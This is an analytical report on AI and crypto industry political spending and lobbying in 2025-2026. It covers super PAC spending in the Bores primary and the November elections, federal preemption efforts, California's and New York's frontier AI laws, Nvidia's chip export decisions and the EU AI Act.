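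Bores was far from leading a crowded field at the time (Weigel 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Leading the Future departed from Fairshake's method by attacking him over AI itself. An early ad said that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation. Bores made the attacks a theme of his campaign, telling voters that Silicon Valley billionaires were trying to stop him.

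By February 2026 Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million on the race, and Public First entered it with $450,000 for Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). A month later, a Public First poll showed Bores leading with 20 percent. Groups sympathetic to him then outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one.

| Source of money | Purpose | Amount |
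|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.15 million |
| Public First | For Bores | about $13 million |
| Other supporters of AI regulation | For Bores | about $6 million |
| A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor | For Micah Lasher, another Assembly member | $10 million |

The first two rows total the $21.3 million that Sledge found the two networks had spent. The higher figure of $27 million in some reports includes the money in the third row, more than half of which came from Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor.

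On June 23 Lasher won with 39.1 percent of the vote to Bores's 35.0 percent, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. The retiring member, Jerry Nadler, and the state's governor supported Lasher. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, wanted a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either.

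Leading the Future had succeeded in defeating Bores, but its response didn't mention him and praised "strong and smart guardrails" on AI. Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because his side had shown how much money it could raise. Before the vote, he had said that Public First would be comfortable with Lasher too. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, was unimpressed and told Politico that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed" (*Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*). Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores.

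Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that the attacks backfired. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began. But Bores also gained from $19 million of spending in his favor, most of which he would presumably not have received if Leading the Future had ignored him. The attack ads could have cost him votes even while the fight as a whole made him a contender.

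The spending was also more even than it looks, because Bloomberg's money and Leading the Future's together came to about $18 million, nearly as much as Bores's supporters spent. The race is therefore weak evidence for or against the effectiveness of campaign spending. It is better evidence that both AI networks misjudged what was at stake, since they spent $21.3 million on a contest between two candidates who had written or sponsored the same law.

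### The November results

Crypto and AI super PACs spent about $250 million on the 2026 elections, including primaries. Roughly $170 million came from crypto groups and $79 million from AI groups. Most of the races they entered were safe for one party. The table lists the 12 competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election, using figures from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

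| Race | Crypto money | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | $64 million for the Republican | none | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | $13.9 million for the Republican | $263,000 for the Republican (Public First) | Republican |
| South Carolina Senate | none | $4.1 million for the Republican (Leading the Future) | Democrat |
| Wisconsin 1st district | $1.9 million for the Republican | none | Democrat |
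| Michigan Senate | $810,000 for the Republican | $1 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Texas Senate | $1.4 million for the Republican | none | Democrat |
| Iowa Senate | $700,000 for the Republican | $171,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | none | $810,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama 2nd district | $200,000 for the Republican | $960,000 for the Republican (Public First) | Democrat |
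| Kansas Senate | none | $81,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st district | none | $509,000 for the Republican (Leading the Future), $612,000 against her | Democrat |
| Colorado 8th district | none | $1.6 million for the Democrat, including $600,000 from Public First | Democrat |

Crypto groups spent about $69 million supporting losing candidates in these races and $14 million supporting a winner. Nearly all of the $69 million was spent in Ohio. Sherrod Brown, whose defeat in 2024 had been Fairshake's proudest achievement that year, won a special election there to return to the Senate.

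AI groups lost much less because they had risked less. They spent about $8 million backing candidates who lost, more than half of it in South Carolina, where the Democrat had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI groups' spending had gone to competitive general elections by late October. He attributes this to growing public hostility towards AI, especially data centres. Leading the Future may also have wanted allies in the next Congress, and the winners of safe seats are easier to predict.

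A Fairshake spokesman said Fairshake had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including Public First's choice in Alabama. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

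### What win rates cannot show

A group can have a high win rate without changing any results, by backing candidates who would have won anyway. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or give one party only a slight edge. If Fairshake's money had no effect and each competitive race were a coin toss, it would still win ten or more of the 18 about 41 percent of the time.

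White gives similar 2024 figures for 39 candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase. Forecasters gave 27 of them at least a 90 percent chance of winning, and another five at least 75 percent. If the first group's chances averaged 95 percent, the second's 82 percent and the other seven candidates' 50 percent, about 33 of the 39, or 85 percent, should have won without any help.

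Backing safe candidates can be worth the money because a super PAC, like the PACs in Chamon and Kaplan's data, may want the goodwill of whoever will hold the seat. In that case, the return comes later, in votes and meetings, so the election result doesn't measure it.

Win rates can understate the effect of money. In *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, Yglesias (2026) writes that the country in 2026 was a little over four points more favourable to Democrats than public information had suggested. Suppose a Republican was one point ahead in the polls and crypto ads won him two more. A four-point surprise would turn his three-point lead into a one-point defeat, even though the ads had worked. Fairshake was badly exposed to such a surprise because it spent about $75 million supporting Republicans and $30 million supporting Democrats (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on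 the midterms*).

Primaries avoid this problem because all the candidates usually belong to the same party. Crypto groups did much better in them. Of the $48.5 million they spent on competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million, or 64 percent, went to the winning side. In Texas, Protect Progress spent nearly $5 million to help Christian Menefee unseat a fellow House Democrat, Al Green. Money probably matters more in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels and often know little about the candidates. But crypto groups chose which primaries to enter, so they may just have been good at spotting winners.

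Campaigning against the industry's money doesn't reliably counter its effect either. In Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026), Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, says that few voters care who is paying for the ads. Stratton's victory in Illinois suggests that some do, but she was also the state's lieutenant governor and may have been a strong candidate anyway.

### Whether the threat worked on anyone else

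A super PAC could lose most of its races and still get what it wants if legislators it never targeted become more careful. Chamon and Kaplan model this threat, and people on several sides of the AI fight think it was the point of attacking Bores. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted politicians to know they would become targets if they pushed for regulation without the industry's input. Public First wanted them to know they could count on its support. Bores warned before the primary that the spending would deter other lawmakers.

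Election results cannot show whether Leading the Future's threat worked. A good test would compare politicians who had reason to fear the group with similar ones who did not, before and after it announced its campaign against Bores. The test could use state legislators planning to run for Congress. If the threat worked, they should have sponsored fewer AI bills after November 2025 than colleagues from the same party and state who were keeping their seats or retiring. Comparing legislators within one state and party matters because public opinion was turning against AI at the same time, which could hide the effect.

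If fear of Fairshake won votes for the crypto industry in Congress, Democrats should have become friendlier to crypto bills after Brown lost in 2024 and should become less friendly now that he has won. The change should be largest among those who expect a difficult re-election. Researchers testing this would also need to ask legislators' staff about bills they considered and dropped, since a bill that nobody introduces leaves no public record.

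Most of the evidence so far comes from people with a stake in the answer. White thinks much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from fear, and that Brown's victory has weakened it. Calvin told Politico that Leading the Future entered the Bores race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians "don't seem particularly afraid of". A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said it was unlikely to mount another attack on that scale.

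Some politicians were not deterred. Lasher promised to pursue AI regulation after watching what happened to Bores. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, criticised AI super PACs throughout his primary for the state Senate and won. But these examples only include politicians who spoke up, so they would miss anyone who quietly gave up on an AI bill.

The best evidence against a strong effect comes from crypto. In September 2026 the Senate blocked the Clarity Act, the industry's proposed rules for trading digital assets. Fairshake had begun the year with more than $193 million, according to Axios' *Leading crypto PAC has already raised $193M for 2026* (2026). With the election only weeks away, its threat should have been near its strongest. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so Fairshake could have swayed several senators and still lost.

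The AI industry should find it harder than the crypto industry did to threaten politicians, because a politician attacked by one AI network can hope for money from the other. Nobody with comparable money opposed Fairshake in 2024, but when Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, others responded with $19 million in his defence. Leading the Future finished the 2026 elections with just over $20 million left, enough for two more $8 million campaigns.

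## What AI firms have won and lost in policy

Companies spend money on elections and lobbying to get the policies they want, so policy outcomes are a better measure of their influence than election results. AI firms have had some large successes and one humiliating defeat. The firms were often on different sides, so a loss for one was sometimes a win for another.

### Overriding state AI laws

AI companies dislike having to follow different rules in each state. *Preemption*, in which a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject, would spare them that. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules, and Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz also wanted a single national standard. It is hard to estimate how much preemption would be worth to them, because many of the state rules it would block are still bills.

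In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. LawAI, a legal research group, says this would have overridden all state laws aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing". Anthropic opposed the moratorium. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

The vote was closer than it looks. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. The day before, a compromise to shorten it to five years had collapsed when one Republican, Marsha Blackburn, withdrew her support. The moratorium probably failed because state officials of both parties wanted to keep their powers. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to it, and few senators want to fight their own governor. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another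 state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that state lawmakers were still resisting a year later.

The industry's biggest political spending came after this defeat. Leading the Future launched the following month. In November 2025 President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and a month later he issued an executive order on the subject (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In it, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the companies still needed Congress.

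Since then, members of Congress have attached more and more regulation to preemption.

| Proposal | What it would do to state laws | New federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Block AI laws for ten years | Essentially none |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Override some AI laws for three years | Transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification |
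| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Override state safeguards | Mandatory safety frameworks, outside checks and enforcement powers |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override AI laws | A duty of care, and power to block unsafe models |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* is the source for the contents of the June draft, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* is the source for those of the FRONTIER Act. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes the Senate draft.

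These proposals would still benefit companies. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the June draft could override three state laws on developers of the most advanced models, presumably those of California, New York and Illinois. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI also opposed the draft as written, but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

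None of this had become law when Congress turned to the midterms. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the elections. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

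Preemption cannot reach 60 votes in the Senate without Democrats, who want federal rules in exchange. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump still opposed regulation in September. These opposing positions explain the stalemate without lobbying. Companies that want preemption have therefore lost so far, while companies that want no federal regulation, including some of the same ones, have been getting their way.

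Companies can also get relief from regulation one state at a time. Colorado has repealed and replaced its landmark AI law, according to a law firm's bulletin cited in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance.

### California's two bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Under the bill, developers of models costing more than $100 million to train would have had to adopt safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. They could also have faced penalties if a model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it.

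Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would support the bill only if it changed. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, then dropped a proposed new state agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Wiener said that the amendments addressed Anthropic's main concerns, which is unusually good evidence of influence because it comes from the person who changed the text. The episode also shows that a company in favour of regulation can weaken a bill.

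Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. His objection may have been sincere, since he signed more than a dozen other AI bills around the same time. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Their opposition gave Newsom political cover that had little to do with campaign money, although not all of it was independent of the industry, since Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up.

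Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Li, to recommend a different approach. Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The law, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act also began as a strong bill and ended up closer to SB 53.

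| Bill | Bars release of a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% |
| SB 53, signed 2025 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | Yes | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
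| RAISE Act, final version | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047's penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing power, and more for more expensive models. SB 53's limit is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations opposed it. The governor who had vetoed the earlier bill heard similar objections from some of the same opponents, but he signed this one after its author had made it much milder. The opponents' loss is a reason not to give them all the credit for the veto.

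Anthropic also had little to lose by supporting SB 53, because it already published a safety framework. In an early 2024 interview for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because this forces competitors to match them without requiring anything more of them. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had published frameworks too, so SB 53 gave Anthropic little advantage over its main rivals.

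Lobbying records are not enough to determine how much any of this effort mattered. California requires companies to name the bills they lobbied on, but not to report how much they spent on each.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. Technology trade groups used those six months to campaign against it, and in November Leading the Future announced that it would campaign against the bill's author, Alex Bores. Hochul proposed replacing much of the text with wording from SB 53, and Bores and his colleagues negotiated a compromise. The compromise removed the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine for a first violation by 90 percent.

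The companies did not get everything they might have wanted. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, which is shorter than California's usual 15 days, and created an office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

New York governors often demand changes in return for signing a bill, so the negotiation was not a sign of unusual influence. Hochul also had reasons to copy California. Trump had signed his order against state AI laws about a week before she acted, and state laws are harder to describe as a patchwork when two large states have nearly identical rules. The companies may still have influenced her, since they had spent months complaining about a patchwork. If that argument persuaded Hochul, the companies got a weaker law without anyone having to defend weaker safety rules.

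### Nvidia's chips and China

Nvidia had more at stake than any other company in these cases. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supplies, and said it would lose about $8 billion in sales in the next quarter.

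Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July, and within days the company announced that the government would allow H20 sales again. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Huang met Trump again in early December. Days later Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. Nvidia's newest chips stayed off limits. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to allow the H200 sales, though it still reviews each application separately.

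Congress also sided with Nvidia over a proposal to make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Some members had tried to put it in the annual defence bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it and negotiators left it out. Anthropic supported the proposal, and Microsoft and Amazon, which buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips, reportedly did too. These companies also had commercial reasons to support it, since priority for American buyers would have helped them get chips, and export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

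Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that AI industry money produced clear "returns" from the Trump administration. Nvidia's experience does not fit the idea that money simply buys policy, because the administration restricted the company's chip three months after the inauguration Nvidia had helped pay for. Huang's meetings came much closer in time to the decisions Nvidia wanted, but they may not have caused those decisions, since presidents also tend to meet chief executives when they are already considering a decision that affects them.

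Trade talks with China are the best alternative explanation for the H20 decision. China had restricted exports of rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers need, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the decision was part of a deal over them. Some of Trump's advisers also believed, as Huang argued, that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If Huang persuaded them, Nvidia's influence came from access and a convenient argument.

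An effect too small for any case study to detect would have justified what Nvidia spent on lobbying. If permission to sell the H200 was worth $3 billion in profit, Nvidia's entire federal lobbying budget for 2025, $4.9 million, would have paid for itself by raising the chance of permission by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

The government's share of the revenue also complicates Tullock's puzzle. On $10 billion of H200 sales, it would come to $2.5 billion, about 500 times what Nvidia spent on lobbying. The favour was therefore not cheap, but the payment would go to the Treasury and would not appear in records of political spending. Permission also did not guarantee sales, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips.

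### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. While negotiating the law in 2023, legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which drew the AI labs into the dispute over the law.

Two of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues independently mentioned the French start-up Mistral. Cédric O, a former senior French official and critic of the technology industry, co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it. Late in 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of general-purpose models. The Act regulated these models but spared many open-source ones some of its duties. France had its own reason to protect its most promising AI company, so its government might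 have argued for self-regulation without O's lobbying.

Opposition went well beyond AI developers. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that more than 160 executives signed an open letter about the costs and legal risks. Their companies included Siemens, Carrefour, Renault and Airbus, and most of them use AI rather than sell it.

The labs had another chance to shape their obligations after the Act passed. Legislators had added the rules for general-purpose models late, so the rules were vague, and the EU left the details to a voluntary code of practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that industry played a significant part in shaping the code, and that the code gives companies considerable discretion over how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

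In July 2025 a group of European chief executives asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The European Commission publicly ruled this out the next day, but in November it proposed a delay. The EU adopted one in 2026 in Regulation 2026/1744, which *Between Niti and Nyaya* lists as the AI Omnibus. The rules for most high-risk uses will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

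The Commission had a practical reason to change its mind, because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. European leaders had also become more worried about falling behind economically, and the Trump administration was pressing them to loosen their technology laws. The delay mostly helps companies that build or use high-risk systems. It did not postpone the main duties of general-purpose model developers, which had applied since August 2025. So the AI labs probably gained less from the delay, the most visible retreat on the AI Act, than the many European companies that use AI did.

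Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to study such influence more systematically. In 100 news articles about the final negotiations on the AI Act and three international AI summits, they found 249 instances that fitted a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture. The most common patterns were arguments that regulation stifles innovation, and breaches or disputed readings of existing laws. The count shows which tactics reporters described, but not which ones worked, and a company can break a privacy law without influencing lawmakers.

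### How insiders describe the influence

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with people from government, universities and think tanks in the United States and Europe, and asked which methods AI companies were using to influence American policy. Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting, which means deciding what problems and solutions policymakers discuss, in 15 interviews. They mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13, influence through academic research in 10, control over information in 9, and donations and gifts in only 4.

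If the interviewees were right, most of the AI firms' influence did not depend on campaign money. Some described companies telling officials that regulation would mean losing an "AI arms race" with China. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details because they know far more than anyone else in the room. Another expert thought the biggest influence came from the appearance of consensus across the industry, which trade associations can create even when their members disagree.

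One interview also offers a little support for the idea that threats work before anyone spends money. In late 2023, more than a year and a half before Leading the Future existed, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. According to one expert, many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.

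These interviews are now old, and donations would surely come up more often today. Wei and colleagues also showed interviewees a list of possible methods, which may have prompted some answers. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. But the interviewees were not uniformly hostile to the industry. Most worried about how much influence companies had but did not think that companies had captured American AI policy.

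Economists have long warned that big firms may seek strict rules to keep out competitors, but only three interviewees discussed AI companies using policy to affect competition. One of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees were more afraid that rules would be too weak or that there would be none at all. What happened to SB 1047 and the RAISE Act fits that fear better than it fits the economists' warning.

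Deciding whether a company has captured a policy requires knowing what would have happened without its influence and whether the result harmed the public. People disagree about the second question as well as the first. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, they got 14 different goals.

### Comparing what companies asked for with what they got

Researchers have also compared public comments with finished policy. In early 2025, the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan, a list of federal priorities that it published that July. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used software to identify the topics in the comments and in the plan. It found that individuals wrote mostly about how AI would affect people's lives, while the plan mainly reflected companies' concerns about security, policy and development. *Lost in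 Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) similarly found that much of what citizens said in consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States never reached the final policy.

The match between companies' comments and the plan does not show that the comments had any effect. In January 2025, before the government asked for comments, Trump ordered officials to write a plan for American dominance in AI. A plan with that aim would have resembled the companies' wishes even if nobody had read their comments. According to IAPP's *AI in every home*, the plan promised to go further than commenters had suggested in speeding up permits for data centres and chip factories. *The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, found that the companies generally favoured light regulation but disagreed on other points.

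*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information to test part of the idea that companies influence agencies by supplying technical evidence that nobody else has. In comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies, so companies may be leaving the formal arguments to them.

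This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with research in public comments. But a company that can explain its position in a private meeting has less need to cite research in its comments. The study also measured what commenters supplied rather than what agencies used, and it did not match comments or lobbying records to final rules.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a case in which results matched requests more closely, that of a California bill requiring developers to disclose what data they used to train AI. Opponents complained that the bill's definitions were vague and that it threatened trade secrets. Committee amendments then narrowed the definition of AI and replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary". When more groups objected in the state Senate, legislators limited the bill to generative AI, which produces text,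 images and similar material.

Each change followed an objection and moved the bill in the direction its opponents wanted, so the opponents very probably influenced the wording. Some changes may still have been ordinary corrections, since a vague definition is a real flaw and a neutral lawyer might have suggested the same fix. The weaker disclosure requirement is harder to explain as a correction, because the public learns less from a summary than from a full description, and the main beneficiaries are developers who would rather not say where their data came from.

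## Reasons for reassurance and reasons for alarm about AI firms

Political spending is low enough that AI firms could spend much more, and so could their opponents. Scott Alexander made this argument in "Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds" (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), soon after Leading the Future launched.

Alexander started from his own version of Tullock's puzzle. Americans spent about $5 billion on the 2018 elections and $12 billion on almonds. The oil industry took in about $500 billion a year, so 2 percent of its revenue would have paid for those elections twice. Because so little is spent, he argued, one or two determined billionaires can distort national politics. He thought crypto investors had done so in 2024, and he expected Leading the Future to succeed in the same way, by attacking supporters of AI regulation in ads that never mentioned AI.

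But low political spending also makes the billionaires easier to oppose. If a thousand well-off people who worried about AI each gave candidates $7,000, they would raise $7 million. Alexander thought this would have more effect than the same amount of super PAC money, because candidates prefer money they can spend themselves. He asked readers to support Alex Bores and, later, Scott Wiener.

The almond comparison shows that rich people could afford to spend far more on politics, but not that the spending would get them anything. Alexander relied on crypto's success in 2024 to argue that it would, but the industry had no rich opponents then and few voters cared about the issue. He also admitted that he could not explain why the oil, gun and defence industries had never tried the same thing.

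### How the forecast turned out

Alexander was mostly right about the ads. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad from Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate who had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. Another ad from an AI super PAC called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The early attacks on Bores over AI were an exception.

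Alexander was also right that others could match the industry's money. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counted $27.9 million of super PAC spending by groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million by groups that want more. But the largest known source of the money for more regulation was Anthropic, another AI company, rather than the committed citizens he had in mind.

His main prediction, that the industry's money would work, has failed so far. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage says it entered. Wiener won his seat in Congress. Bores lost, but to another supporter of the law he had written.

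The 2026 elections were not a fair test, though, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The Democrats that Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Two other groups, which campaign against AI industry money, targeted ten candidates. All ten lost, but nine were Republicans. Leading the Future, which says it is planning for 2028, might have done better in an ordinary year, and its opponents might have done worse.

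### The case for reassurance

The strongest reason for reassurance is that voters and parties have far more influence over policy than any company's money. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a much tougher AI bill in 2027, although President Trump would still have to sign it. Democrats were on course for as many as 56 Senate seats, and with 56 they would need only four Republican votes to reach 60. Yet Hashim thinks AI itself decided few votes outside local contests. If so, the biggest recent change in AI firms' political prospects came from an election that was decided on other issues and that the firms could not realistically have bought.

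Disagreement among the firms weakens their threats too, since a legislator whom one AI network attacks can hope for money from the other.

Companies also struggle to get their way on issues the public is watching. Hillier's *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work* applies figures from the political scientist Christine Mahoney to AI. In Mahoney's American cases, 40 percent of lobbyists fully achieved their goals when the press had published nothing about the issue, and none did when it had published more than 50 stories. Lobbyists fully succeeded 60 percent of the time on niche issues and 7 percent of the time on issues affecting the whole economy or society. When two camps were in conflict, 70 percent of lobbyists failed completely, compared with 30 percent of those who had an issue to themselves.

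These figures come from only 65 cases and from lobbyists' own reports. Reporters also prefer to cover fights, so a fight may explain both the coverage and the failure. Still, AI firms' experience with data centres fits the pattern. In November 2026 voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, an issue on which the large AI companies broadly want the same thing.

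However, the difficulty of changing policy helps companies that want no new AI rules. In the cases Mahoney studied, 81 percent of lobbyists defending existing policy had at least some success, compared with 41 percent of those seeking change.

### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper developed the best-known theory of how public attention limits business. In *Quiet politics and business power*, Culpepper (2011) studied European and Japanese rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. A takeover can cost thousands of people their jobs, but voters rarely follow the rules that govern it, so parties and legislatures mostly stay away. Organised managers end up writing the rules through skilled lobbying and legislators' deference to their expertise. Campaign donations matter much less. Culpepper concludes that "business power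 goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares.

Public attention draws politicians and journalists into an issue. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, gives the example of accounting firms' conflicts of interest, a dull subject until the energy company Enron collapsed. Once the public is angry, politicians can win votes by taking up the issue, and journalists have a reason to learn the technical details. Business then loses the advantage of being the only side that understands the subject.

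*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes one exception, a Swiss vote on an inheritance tax in which business associations persuaded the public that the tax would put small firms out of business. Businesses were united on that issue, whereas AI firms are often divided. Quiet politics also works for other organised groups, such as Danish trade unions, so AI safety groups could use it too.

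Voters can pay attention to only a few issues at once, and the AI issue they seem to have chosen is data centres. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. This probably overstates how much AI mattered, since people may agree that something was important when a pollster suggests it.

Many other AI issues are still obscure. They include the definitions that decide which companies a law covers, the technical standards that count as compliance, the exact scope of preemption and the approval of individual chip exports. Each of these could matter a great deal to an AI company, but few candidates could campaign on them. The 40 federal consultations in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* drew an average of only 67 comments each, excluding short notes and mass mailings.

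An issue can also get wide public attention while its details get little. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, argue that voters have put AI on the agenda, but that the winning Democrats agree little on what to do about it. Public pressure may therefore force Congress to pass an AI law while leaving the wording to whoever offers a draft.

### The case for alarm

The AI industry has fewer leading companies than most, so each has less reason to leave political spending to the others. According to Gage's figures, four people gave Leading the Future a total of $75 million: the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife Anna. A group this small can pay for a campaign without an association to organise it.

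Because the AI industry is concentrated, both sides of a policy debate get funding when the firms disagree. The danger is therefore greater when they agree and the public is not watching. For example, a vague duty to disclose training data would suit almost every developer, so no rival would have a commercial reason to fund the opposition.

AI firms also have a lot of money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to the Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money. A rule that changed one company's value by 1 percent would be worth about $10 billion to its owners, so they could justify spending up to about $100 million to raise the chance of a favourable decision by one percentage point.

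AI firms could afford to spend more on politics. Bombardini and Trebbi calculate that the $288 million Elon Musk spent on the 2024 elections equaled about 0.25 percent of the annual revenue of Tesla and SpaceX, five times the average share in their study. If Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia each spent that share of a year's revenue on one election, they would spend a total of about $1.2 billion, a third of what all outside groups spent on the 2026 House and Senate races. Musk spent his own money, so the comparison shows only what such companies could afford. The oil industry has long been able to afford a similar increase in spending but has not made one.

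Companies may not need to spend money on politics to influence it. An article in American Affairs argues that lobbying is neither sufficient nor necessary for corporate power, because companies also gain influence as people and governments come to rely on their products. A government that runs its offices on a company's AI models would hesitate to do anything that might interrupt the service.

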